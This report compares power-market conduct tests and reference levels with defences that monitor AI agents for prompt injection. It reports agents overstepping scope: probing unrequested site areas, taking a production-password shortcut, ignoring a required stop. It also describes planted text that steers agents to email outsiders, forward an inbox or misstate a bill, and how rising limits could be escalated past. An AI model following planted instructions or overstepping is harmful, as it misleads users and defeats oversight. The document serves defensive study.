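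Before the task starts, a language model turns the user's request into hard rules. A rule can restrict a value (email only this address), a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or a total (at most three emails). Another hard rule limits the agent to tools used in earlier runs of similar tasks. If a tool call breaks a hard rule, the software blocks it and tells the agent which one.

RATION's softer limits apply to three running totals: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each limit is normally the 95th percentile of the totals from earlier harmless runs. The software does not combine the three totals into a risk score.

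When a total passes its limit, or the next call would push it over, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the action is necessary. The agent can drop the call or propose it again. After each hold, the limit that triggered it rises to 1.5 times its previous value.

In one example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person. Planted text in the document tells the agent to also email an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. A hard rule blocks the email to the auditor because the user named only one recipient. The agent continues with the planted task until it reaches the limit on calls that change data, which triggers a hold. It then drops the planted task and finishes the user's.

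Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defense | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

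When there was no attack, agents with RATION completed about as many tasks as those without it. The largest drop, five percentage points on AgentDyn, was well within the margin of error. Of 13 other defenses, only one let fewer attacks through than RATION on DTap, and agents using it completed 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

DTap is the most informative of the four. It covers 14 fields of work, and an automated attacker devised its attacks. In its coding, legal and medical tasks, more than a third of attacks still succeeded against RATION. The near-perfect results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo are weaker evidence about current agents, because Du and colleagues ran those tests on an older model, GPT-4.1. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost all of those attacks without any defense, which left too little to measure.

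The hard rules accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, rules for single calls, based on the user's request, cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals, also based on the request, cut it to 9.1%, and adding the list of permitted tools cut it to 5.9%. The softer limits lowered it further to 1.4%, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the hard rules cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the softer limits made no further difference.

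The softer limits are the part of RATION most like a conduct test, since they compare behavior with an estimate of normal and tolerate some excess. They contributed little, which is unsurprising because one email to the wrong person can complete an attack without making any total unusual. Moving the limits between the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the highest value in earlier runs changed the attack success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

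Counting may be more useful when an agent acts unsafely without being attacked. In another test, agents looked for a web page that was missing. With no defense, they did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, mostly by probing parts of the site that the user had not asked about. The rate fell to zero with RATION and to 25% with the best of the other defenses. Du and colleagues credit the running totals, because each new attempt looks reasonable on its own. But there were only 12 such tasks, and the comparison covered RATION as a whole, so the hard rules may have contributed.

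### Limits that rise after each hold

In New England, a seller that fails the tests loses its tolerance until conditions change, whereas RATION raises a soft limit each time an agent reaches it. If the limit on calls that change data starts at 10, it rises to 15 after the first hold, 22.5 after the second and about 114 after the sixth. An agent following planted instructions could therefore make more than 100 changes with only six holds from this limit, though the limits on total calls and tokens would probably cause others. The agent also decides whether to continue after a hold, and the planted text may still be in its context.

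The increase keeps harmless runs from being held repeatedly. If each limit is set at the 95th percentile, about one harmless run in 20 will exceed it, so with three limits, up to 15% of harmless runs will be held at least once. If the limit stayed at 10, an agent with 40 legitimate changes to make would be held at every change after the tenth.

Du and colleagues did not test the factor of 1.5 separately, but they let attackers adapt to the system. On DTap's telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked and had up to 200 attempts at each task raised the success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successful attacks from these repeated attempts altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and none relied on gradual escalation. In one case the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 with a normal call, then told the user it was $80.00 because a false description included an instruction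 to round up. When the software restored the original descriptions, the success rate fell to 1.2%. These results are some evidence that escalation is not the easiest way past RATION, but weaker evidence about attacks that need many actions, such as copying a large database a few records at a time.

A company could let limits rise and still contain escalation by allowing one increase and sending the second hold to an employee, or by setting a hard ceiling at three times the original limit. It could also copy New England's penalty by restricting an agent that fails the test to reading data for the rest of the task. This restriction would limit the damage, but it would not deter an agent the way losing $5,000 deters a seller, since Du and colleagues point out that real-world consequences don't deter agents.

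New York's formula suggests another approach for payments. Suppose a company pays $500,000 in bills a year and is willing to risk 2% of that, or $10,000, on unexplained overpayments. If 50 payments a year exceed the expected amount, the check could let each one exceed it by up to $200. If 500 did, the tolerance would fall to $20.

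## Reference levels: estimating a plant's normal bid

A plant's reference level determines how high it can bid before it fails the conduct test, and it replaces any bid that fails. Plant C in the three-plant town has a marginal cost of $35. If the operator estimates $45, C can bid up to $145 while pivotal, and a bid above that limit drops only to $45. If the operator estimates $25, the limit is $100 and a failed bid drops to $25, which could make C sell power for less than it costs to produce.

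Under NYISO's rules, reference levels should reflect a plant's marginal cost. Operators cannot observe that cost directly, so they infer it from the plant's past bids, the prices at which it has run, or its fuel use and other expenses.

### Past bids

NYISO first looks at the bids it accepted from the plant over the most recent 90 days and uses the lower of their mean and median. If it accepted five bids from C, at $34, $35, $36, $38 and $57, the mean is $40 and the median is $36, so the reference level is $36. The $57 bid, which C may have made on a day when it had market power, raises the mean by $4.25 but the median by only $0.50.

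Operators count only bids from competitive periods to keep past abuse out of the estimate, but they define those periods differently. Adelowo and Bohland found no definition in New York's 2020 rules. At MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central US and part of Canada, a period was competitive if no transmission line was full. In New England, a period counted as competitive if the software had scheduled the plant in the normal price order. That is a weak filter because the software schedules a pivotal company's plant in price order even when its bid contains a large markup.

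Market operators also differ in which hours they count. NYISO leaves out nights, weekends, holidays and all bids below $15. A plant that is expensive to restart might bid $10 for eight hours overnight to make sure it stays on, then $35 for the other 16 hours. Its average bid over the whole day is $26.67, well below its cost, but NYISO would count only the $35 bids. MISO calculated separate levels for peak and off-peak hours, and New England made no distinction. Adelowo and Bohland say it is unclear which version comes closest to a competitive bid.

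Old bids also reflect old fuel prices. Suppose C burns 10 MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas for each MWh, and gas has risen from $3 to $4 per MMBtu since C made its bids. Each MWh now costs $10 more to produce, so adding $10 to every old bid raises the reference level from $36 to $46. This is one simple way to adjust for fuel prices, but according to Adelowo and Bohland, operators do not specify exactly how they do it.

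### Past prices

If a plant has too few usable bids, NYISO uses the prices at the plant's location. It takes the hours in which the plant ran over the past 90 days and averages the prices in the cheaper half. Suppose C ran in eight hours, at prices of $36, $38, $40, $42, $50, $60, $90 and $200. The cheaper half averages $39. In the rules that Adelowo and Bohland reviewed, New England, MISO and California used only the cheapest quarter, which averages $37 here.

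The method assumes that a plant that runs at a price of $36 probably costs no more than about $36 to run. The hour at $200 is much less informative, because C would have run at any price above its cost. NYISO removes hours when the assumption fails, such as when it ordered the plant to run for reliability, or when the plant had started the day before and was still completing its minimum running time.

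The estimate can be far too high for cheap plants. Plant A costs $20 to run, but the price in the town's ordinary hour is $30 because B sets it. If the price never falls below $30, A's reference level will be at least B's cost of $30. The method works better for a plant that often sets the price itself.

### Costs

A cost-based level adds up what it takes to produce one more MWh:

reference level = (heat rate × fuel price) + emissions + maintenance + opportunity cost

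The heat rate is the amount of fuel a plant burns per MWh. C burns 10 MMBtu per MWh at $3 per MMBtu, so its fuel costs $30 per MWh. If emission permits cost $2 per MWh and wear on the machinery costs $3, the total is $35 per MWh.

Opportunity cost is the profit a plant expects to lose later by running now. Suppose C's environmental permit limits it to a fixed number of hours a year, and C expects to use them all. If it can sell power for $60 in August, each MWh it produces today costs it $25 in lost profit, and its reference level should be $60. Opportunity cost is the hardest part of the formula to check because it depends on a forecast. It matters most for batteries, whose main cost is often the lost chance to sell at another time. For plants that store power from the grid, NYISO consults the owner or makes its own estimate instead of using past bids or prices.

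The seller has to supply much of the data. NYISO accepts a reference level agreed in consultation only if the consultation took place before the bid, so a seller can't produce a new cost estimate to excuse a bid that has already failed.

California also allows a negotiated level. The seller proposes a figure, and if the operator doesn't accept it immediately, they negotiate. For example, C might propose $48 because it needs frequent repairs, and the operator might settle on $41 after seeing the repair bills. A negotiated level can cover unusual costs that a standard formula leaves out, but it depends on how well each side bargains.

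### Which method comes first

The New York entry below follows NYISO's own rules. The others come mainly from Adelowo and Bohland's review of rules from 2019 and 2020.

| Operator | Methods |
|---|---|
| New York (NYISO) | Past bids, then past prices, then costs agreed with the seller. If these fail, NYISO's own estimate or the bids of similar plants |
| New England (ISO-NE) | Past bids by default, with past prices and costs as alternatives |
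| MISO | Past bids by default, with past prices and costs as alternatives |
| California (CAISO) | Past prices, negotiation or costs |
| PJM | Costs |

New England, New York and MISO all ranked cost-based levels last, with some exceptions. The 2025 version of ISO New England's market rules has a section on when a cost-based level overrides the usual order.

Identical plants in the same market can therefore have different reference levels. Suppose two plants both cost $35 to run. One has a cost-based level of $35, and the other has a level of $45 because it has often bid above cost. In one of New England's cut-off areas, where the tolerance is the lower of $25 or 50%, the first plant can bid up to $52.50 and the second up to $67.50.

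For three and a half years after a new plant in New York first produces power, its reference level is the higher of its normal level and an average of local peak prices from the year before it opened, adjusted for fuel. The rule is presumably meant to avoid discouraging construction, but it lets new plants bid well above their running costs.

### Fuel price adjustments

Gas prices can rise sharply during a cold spell, and if the reference level lags behind, the software can cut a legitimate bid. If C's gas goes from $3 to $12 overnight, its cost rises from $35 to $125. With the old reference level, C's limit in a New England cut-off area is $52.50, so a $125 bid fails, but with the correct reference level the limit is $150 and the bid passes.

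Operators therefore let sellers report their own fuel costs. In New York, sellers must watch their reference levels and tell NYISO when their fuel or its price changes. They can send the new figure with the bid. For the day-ahead auction, it must arrive by 4:45 a.m., 15 minutes before bidding closes. NYISO can screen the figures automatically against thresholds it publishes, and a seller whose figure falls outside them must contact NYISO directly. Sellers don't have to send invoices with their bids, but they must keep them in case NYISO or its market monitor asks for them.

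A seller could abuse the procedure by reporting $12 gas when it paid $3, which would raise its limit from $52.50 to $150. If NYISO finds that a seller submitted inaccurate fuel information in its own favor, it stops using that plant's submissions for 30 days. The ban is 60 days the second time and 120 days after that, and a year without a ban resets the count. NYISO also generally refuses to count the cost of gas that a plant burned without the pipeline's authorization. For plants that can burn either of two fuels, New England checks afterwards whether they bid on the basis of the expensive fuel and then burned the cheap one.

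If NYISO fails to use the best fuel information it has and this affects clearing prices, it must report the effect to FERC and market participants.

### When the last megawatts cost more

A single fuel price per plant can be wrong even when it is up to date. Suppose C can buy enough gas for 60 MW at $3, but has to pay $6 for the gas it needs to produce the other 40 MW. The first 60 MW cost $35 per MWh and the last 40 cost $65. If the reference level reflects only the cheaper gas, the software cuts the bid for the last 40 MW to $35 when it mitigates the plant. ISO New England (2023) explained in a presentation on possible rule changes that a plant in this position may have to produce more than makes economic sense. If the clearing price is $50, C has to run its last 40 MW at a loss of $15 per MWh, or $600 an hour, even though another plant could have produced the power for less.

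Using the higher gas price for the whole plant would cause the opposite problem. The reference level for the first 60 MW would be $65 instead of $35, so C could add a large markup to that cheaper output. ISO New England proposed letting a seller submit fuel prices that vary with quantity. C could then report $3 gas up to 60 MW and $6 gas above that, and the software would calculate a separate reference level for each part of the bid.

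FERC accepted the change on November 21, 2024. The order left the start date open and required ISO New England to give at least 15 days' notice of it (FERC, *Summaries November 2024 Commission Meeting*, 2024). In May 2026, ISO New England's internal market monitor, which had supported the proposal, still described its benefits in the future tense.

Some plants need more than one reference level because their costs depend on which turbines are running. A plant with two gas turbines and a steam turbine can run with one gas turbine or both, and its cost per MWh may differ greatly between these configurations. A single reference level may be too strict for one and too lenient for the other. Since 2020 the monitor has recommended letting owners select the configuration they plan to use and adjust the reference level to match. It thinks the risk of mitigation may deter some owners from offering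 configurations that would be cheaper for consumers. ISO New England has not put the change in its work plan.

### A test on Spanish and Portuguese bids

Adelowo and Bohland tested how accurately past bids can be used to estimate costs. They studied the day-ahead auction for Spain and Portugal, which had no automated mitigation. For each day in the week of December 4–10, 2017, they estimated reference levels for coal and gas plants from bids over the previous 90 days. They measured each plant's true cost by adding up its fuel, carbon permits, maintenance and taxes. They compared New York's method with three alternatives.

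The researchers had to adapt New York's filters because sellers in Spain and Portugal often bid close to zero to keep a running plant on, or close to the €180.30 price cap to keep an idle plant off. These bids are a poor guide to cost, so the researchers dropped all bids below €20 or above €125, about a third of the total.

The first alternative, which they call the best-response method, works backwards from the assumption that a company chooses the most profitable price. Suppose a company sells 100 MW at $50, has already sold 40 MW of that at a fixed price, and would lose 4 MW of sales for every $1 it added to its price. Raising the price by $1 would bring in $60 more on the 60 MW that are not under contract, but the company would lose its margin on 4 MW. If $50 is the most profitable price, the gain and the loss must be about equal. The margin is therefore $60 ÷ 4, or $15, and the cost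 is $35. In general:

marginal cost = price − (uncontracted sales ÷ sales lost per $1 increase)

The second alternative keeps New York's method but uses only bids from plants that appear to be running already, since an idle plant may add the cost of starting up to its bid. A plant is assumed to be running if it bids a very low price for the first part of its output.

The third adds pooling, in which all the plants in a group share one reference level based on the group's bids. An algorithm sorted the 89 plants by size and efficiency into four groups: large coal, small coal, large gas and small gas.

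| Method | Plants covered | Average error per MWh | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's past-bid method | 82 | €11.52 | €6.95 | €67.76 |
| Best response | 85 | €8.92 | €5.10 | €36.76 |
| Past bids of running plants | 72 | €7.27 | €4.32 | €61.57 |
| Pooled bids of similar plants | 89 | €2.77 | €2.06 | €9.50 |

The plants' costs averaged a little over €50, so New York's method was off by more than a fifth. Most of its errors favored the seller, and its levels averaged €6.11 too high. The pooled levels averaged €1.61 too low, mainly because owners of coal plants often bid below cost when they had contracts to fulfill.

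Pooling also produced a level for every plant, including those with too few bids of their own. In *It's in the Data*, a shorter account of the study, Adelowo and Bohland (2023) point out that an operator could assign a newly built plant to a group right away. The best-response method is harder to use because it requires each company's contract position, which the researchers had to estimate from the bids.

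The results probably overstate somewhat how well pooling works. The "true" costs are estimates, calculated largely from fuel prices and plant efficiency, and the algorithm also used efficiency to form the groups. If a plant had an unusually expensive gas contract, both the pooled level and the "true" cost could fail to reflect it. The study also covers only one week in one market. Still, the gap between €11.52 and €2.77 is large enough that only big errors in the cost estimates would reverse the ranking.

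Adelowo and Bohland also simulated mitigation with the pooled levels. The software would have cut bids in four of the week's 168 hours. In those hours, buyers' gains from trade rose by 25.6%, sellers' fell by 32.9%, and the total rose by about 6.5%. These changes are relative to no mitigation, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from better reference levels. The simulation also assumes that sellers would have bid the same way if they had known about the checks.

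### Reference creep

The Spanish and Portuguese companies had no reference levels to influence, so the errors in the study arose without any attempt to manipulate the estimates. US sellers do have a reason to manipulate them. In reference creep, a seller raises its bids in unchecked hours so that its reference level will be higher when the checks apply.

Suppose C costs $35 to run and its nearest competitor bids $50. In hours when the operator doesn't check its bid, C can bid $49 and still sell its power. New York's method uses the lower of the mean and the median, so C has to raise more than half of the bids that count, or the median stays at $35. If 60% of the bids are at $49 and the rest at $35, the reference level is the mean, $43.40. If C bids $49 in every hour that counts for 90 days, its reference level reaches $49. Under New England's limits for cut-off areas, that $14 increase raises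 C's highest passing bid by $21, from $52.50 to $73.50. If a bid fails, the operator now lowers it only to $49. The main risk for C is that a competitor starts bidding $40 and takes its sales while C is raising its reference level.

Each increase in the reference level could lead to another. If C bids $73 in a checked hour, the bid passes. If the operator then counts it as an accepted competitive bid, it helps raise the next reference level. New England's broad definition of a competitive period would not clearly rule out counting it.

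The evidence that sellers do this comes from laboratory experiments. Adelowo and Bohland cite an experiment by Shawhan and colleagues (2011), which found that bidders with enough market power had an incentive to raise their bids in unmitigated periods to influence their reference levels. Kiesling and Wilson (2007) examined how automated mitigation affects prices and investment in another experiment. Fusar Bassini and colleagues refer to two experiments with human participants in which sellers manipulated mitigation, for example by inflating reference levels, and add that nobody had tested these findings on real market data. The experiments therefore show that reference creep can be profitable, but not how common it is.

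Adelowo and Bohland found no measures against reference creep in the rules they reviewed, though New York's rules let NYISO exclude bids that would move a reference level far from marginal cost. NYISO needs a separate estimate of marginal cost to identify those bids, and with a good estimate it would have little need for past bids to set the reference level.

Pooling makes manipulation harder because a seller has to move the whole group's level. If C's owner submits a tenth of the bids in its group and raises them all by $14, the group's average rises by only $1.40. The increase also helps competitors in the group, and C's bids stand out from those of similar plants. The protection is weaker if a few companies own most of the group. A company with half of the bids could raise the average by $7 with the same $14 increase. In the Spanish and Portuguese sample, six companies produced all the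 coal power.

### Cost data or past bids

New England's internal monitor wants the operator, ISO New England, to rely more on costs. It has found cases where past bids or past prices produced "unreasonably high reference levels". This could happen because old bids included markups or because past prices tend to overstate the costs of cheap plants. The monitor first asked for a review in its report for 2022 and now considers the issue more pressing, but the review is not in ISO New England's work plan.

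Cost-based levels can also be too high. Adelowo and Bohland point out that owners have an incentive to overstate their heat rates or maintenance costs, and regulators can't fully verify the figures. Even in PJM, which has long experience with cost-based levels, the independent monitor complained in 2019 that sellers were submitting costs strategically.

Estimates made honestly can also be wrong. To measure markups, New England's monitor reruns the day-ahead auction with its own estimates of marginal cost in place of the bids. For 2023 this gave a markup of −2.2%, meaning that actual prices were lower than if everyone had bid at estimated cost. The monitor attributes this to gas plants often bidding below cost around that time, but slightly overestimated costs would produce the same result. The markup also depends on how the monitor estimates costs, since its figures for earlier years fell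 when it changed its method.

For ordinary coal and gas plants, the case for cost data is still stronger, because a grid operator can check each part separately. It can compare a reported gas price with a market index, compare a heat rate with those of similar plants, and ask for repair bills. A past bid combines cost, markup and strategy in one number, and no document shows how much of a $49 bid is markup. Adelowo and Bohland estimated costs for 89 plants without privileged access to the owners' accounts, which suggests that a grid operator could do at least as well. Cost data has less of an advantage for batteries and plants with limited running hours, because most of their cost has to be estimated from forecasts of future prices.

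Pooled bids could be used to check reported costs. New York already allows an average of similar plants' bids, though only when its preferred methods fail. Suppose C reports a cost of $48 and similar plants bid $36 on average. Staff could ask C for evidence and accept the $48 if C has an old turbine that burns more gas. Applying the pooled level automatically would be riskier. In a New England cut-off area, a reference level of $36 would let C bid up to $54, enough to cover its cost. But if the operator dispatched C manually, the 10% tolerance would limit its bid to $39.60, and an honest bid of $48 would fail the check.

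## Reference behavior: estimating what an AI agent should normally do

A conduct test for AI agents needs a reference behavior, an estimate of what a well-behaved agent would do on the same task. Most ways of estimating a plant's normal bid have a rough equivalent for agents.

| Market method | Agent version | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own accepted bids | The agent's own accepted history | Records of past runs that someone has judged harmless |
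| Bids of similar plants | Behavior of similar agents on similar tasks | Records from many agents, and a way to group tasks |
| Fuel, maintenance and other costs | An estimate of what the task requires | The user's request, and a list of tools and their effects |
| A level negotiated with the seller | A scope agreed with the user or operator | Written rules |

Past market prices have no counterpart for AI agents, because an agent's actions have no market price. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between methods that learn normal behavior from past runs and methods that check the current run against explicit rules. Histories and peer comparisons depend on data that takes time to collect, while task estimates and agreed scopes can work from an agent's first day.

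### The agent's own history

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the published system closest to a reference level based on accepted bids. The system records which tools an agent calls, in what order, and with what inputs and results, and it learns the usual patterns from past normal runs. It gets these records from network traffic, so it needs no access to the model.

One example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. In past runs, the agent always analyzed the patient's description before choosing a department, so a run that chooses the department first fails the check. The agent sometimes chose orthopedics before psychiatry and sometimes after, so either order passes. A second check tests whether the steps make sense together. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even if the order of the calls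 is familiar.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on healthcare and corporate purchasing tasks, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs of each. Its F1 score was 0.93 in healthcare and 0.96 in purchasing. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal runs caught, and 1 is perfect. Both tasks follow a routine, but a coding agent rarely does the same job twice, so an unfamiliar sequence of calls is much weaker evidence that it is behaving abnormally.

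Describing actions more coarsely can make unlike tasks comparable. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts every step into one of four types: planning, reading something new, verifying earlier work, and everything else, such as writing files or running commands. The resulting sequence doesn't depend on the names of the tools. But it can hide important differences, because opening a manual and opening a password file for the first time both count as reading something new.

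A baseline built from past behavior can also come to treat bad behavior as normal, as happens with reference levels in reference creep. New York's grid operator drops a bid from its reference calculation after 90 days, but TraceAegis keeps every relationship it has learned, and new runs can only add more. If staff accept even one run in which a purchasing agent pays before getting approval, that sequence could count as normal indefinitely.

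### Similar agents on similar tasks

A new agent with no history can be compared with its peers. The peer group has to depend on the task, because sending 500 emails is normal for an agent that distributes a newsletter and alarming for one that is arranging a meeting. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first treated a bad run as a statistical outlier. It turned each step into a list of numbers, averaged the steps, and looked for runs whose averages were far from the rest. This gave an F1 score below 0.70, because averaging hid one bad step among many good ones. A model trained to judge whether a run fitted its task reached about 0.82, although it still ignored the order of the steps.

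Suitable data are scarce, so *TrajAD* (2026) had to assemble its own collection of normal and abnormal runs to train a model that checks a run as it proceeds and halts it when a step goes wrong. Even a large collection doesn't guarantee good results. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial runs but flagged 66.7% of harmless runs.

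Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that a detector can score well in a test and still be of little use. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial runs in five fields of work. One detector, which used tool counts and features such as run length, scored a hijacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs are hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts are correct. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 would be hijacked, and if the detector caught 16 of them, it would also flag about 195 harmless runs.

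The detectors also failed to carry over to new data. None of those trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on runs from AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used to test RATION. A company that borrows peer data may therefore learn little about its own agents. The exception was AlignmentCheck, a monitor in which a language model reads the user's request and judges whether each action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It scored hijacked AgentDojo runs above harmless ones 93% of the time without training on either benchmark. But it still raised too many false alarms. With an open model, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate. Still, the result suggests that comparing actions with the user's request carries over to new data better than comparing them with the habits of other agents.

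### What the task requires

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a cost-based reference level is the set of tool calls that a task needs, with any other call treated as a departure. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls, including limits on their inputs. The software blocks any call not on the list.

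Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes adding tools to read messages and post to Slack. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model may follow it and propose adding permission to send email.

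A separate program, an SMT solver, compares each proposed list with the previous one by logic alone. The new list takes effect immediately unless it permits something the previous one didn't, in which case someone has to approve it. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents and 1.0% against agents with Progent. On ASB, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person instead reviewed the initial list and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The gain is smaller with agents that resist attacks on their own. Without any defense, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.5% with Progent.

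In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues permitted non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the tests did not rely purely on an estimate of what each task needed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees hold only if its rules are correct and complete, and that Progent does not stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

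Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, express the estimate as an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what one request permits. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action (such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting), the records covered, the largest permitted effect, a confidence score and an expiry time. Only the user's message can grant permission, not a document that the agent reads. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, an entry of 2350 fails the check. The software hides tools that the request doesn't justify. For each remaining call, it either denies the call, asks for clarification, sends the call for some form of review, or executes it.

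Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates and propose calls for 34 artificial tasks, three times each. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for review but executed no unsafe action. However, it also completed no task without review in the 108 trials with harmless tasks. Only 36 of those 108 trials produced a usable draft, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

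The models were much better at recognizing the kind of action than its limits. In a separate test, they identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the right records in only 18% to 58%. A grid operator would have a similar problem if it knew that a plant burned gas but not how much. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the limits on the amount or the records were missing or too weak. Zhu and Wang calculated that stricter limits would have rejected all 40 but also reduced the number of usable drafts from 36 to 15.

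### Rules agreed beforehand

Before an agent starts, a company can agree with a user or a software supplier on what the agent may do, much as California's grid operator negotiates with sellers. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a simple language for writing such limits as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, make it reconsider, or carry out an alternative action set in advance.

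With hand-written rules, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of unsafe code, and a robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in its test. The robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But people wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks the code test covered, so the results mainly show that rules work against dangers someone has foreseen.

Rules written by a language model caught 87.3% of risky code. Some were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one meant to prevent dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

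Many agents now use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular job. Skills often contain rules in ordinary language, but usually nothing enforces them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, describe a system that turns these rules into checks on the whole run:

1. The software converts every tool call into a standard record of the action, its inputs and its result.
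2. A language model translates the skill's rules into a formal language, using only actions and names that appear in the run.
3. An SMT solver tests whether the next call would break a rule, given everything that came before.
4. If it would, the software blocks the call and identifies the broken rule.

A rule can forbid an action, require one step before another, or require that two steps concern the same file. In one example, an agent processes video for a self-driving car. It has to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using it, but it validates only the final output. Each call is acceptable alone, so checking calls one at a time doesn't reveal the missing validation step.

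Li and colleagues compared four checks on 152 recorded runs. The agent broke a written rule in 72 of them and followed the rules in 80.

| Check | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The comparison favors VIGIL, because many of the violations depend on several steps, and AgentSpec and Progent check one call at a time. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL's F1 score was 0.942 and the language model's was 0.941. VIGIL took 4.4 seconds per run on average. Nearly all of that time went to translating the rules, which a company could do once per skill and then store the result.

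VIGIL's errors came from two sources. It missed a violation when a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because both steps happened inside a single tool call. It also wrongly flagged an agent for moving one meeting, because the translation had turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about all calendar changes.

Li and colleagues also ran published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for outside commands. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were correct. One Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after its version check failed. In other cases the rules had gaps. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed.

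An agent can also do its job badly without leaving its scope. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an operational envelope that covers an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and degree of independence. It also describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Screening names was the agent's job, so a check on its permissions alone would not have caught the error.

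### A coding agent asks for a password

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a company's billing software. The test cannot log in to its database, so the agent asks the company's password store for credentials. It might do this for any of three reasons:

- The test needs the password for the test database, which contains only invented data.
- Someone has planted a comment in the code that tells the agent to fetch the production password, which opens real customer records.
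- Nobody has planted anything, but the agent wants the production password as a shortcut, because the test passes with it.

In this example, the agent has never worked on a database test, and its peers, which are copies of the same model, often take the shortcut. The task estimate uses only the words of the request. The agreed scope permits the test password and forbids the production password.

| Method | Test password | Production password, planted comment | Production password, shortcut |
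|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Similar agents | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Task estimate | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Agreed scope | Passes | Flags | Flags |

The history check can't distinguish a first legitimate request from a first theft. The peer comparison passes the planted request because it looks just like the shortcut the other copies take, so a fault shared by the copies can hide an attack. The task estimate flags the test password because "fix the failing test" doesn't mention a database. If the software updated the estimate after the login error, as Progent does, it could propose adding the test password and ask for approval. The agreed scope gives the right answer each time, but only because someone thought about passwords in advance.

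The agent could also explain its own actions, much as New York's sellers report their own fuel prices. *EPISTEME* (2026) makes a coding agent state each command's type and the reason for it. The software runs the command, compares the project's files before and after, and records any mismatch with the statement. This check could expose an agent that claims to be reading a file while it deletes one. It would be less useful here, because an agent taking the shortcut could truthfully say that it needs a password to run the test, and fetching the password may not change any project files.

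### When the right action is a matter of judgment

Whether an agent should have used the production password depends on what the user meant, what the company allows and how much harm seems likely. Unlike a gas plant's running cost, which is a physical fact even when the operator measures it badly, this can't be measured.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, tested how much making intentions explicit helps. They gave agents ambiguous requests, such as to cancel jobs or restart a service. The planning model had no tools. Before each step it had to state a goal, quote the user's words and define the scope, and a smaller, trusted model then wrote the tool call. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 96 runs, the same number as when a reviewer saw only the user's words and the proposed command. When the reviewer also saw the goal and the quotation, the number fell to 2,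 but the number of runs with unfinished work rose from 76 to 87.

Even after the researchers clarified the terms in the requests, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything still changed something they shouldn't have. The planning model had to decide which jobs or files the user meant, and the trusted model could not see the system to check that choice. A genuine quotation from the user does not prove that the user authorized the action.

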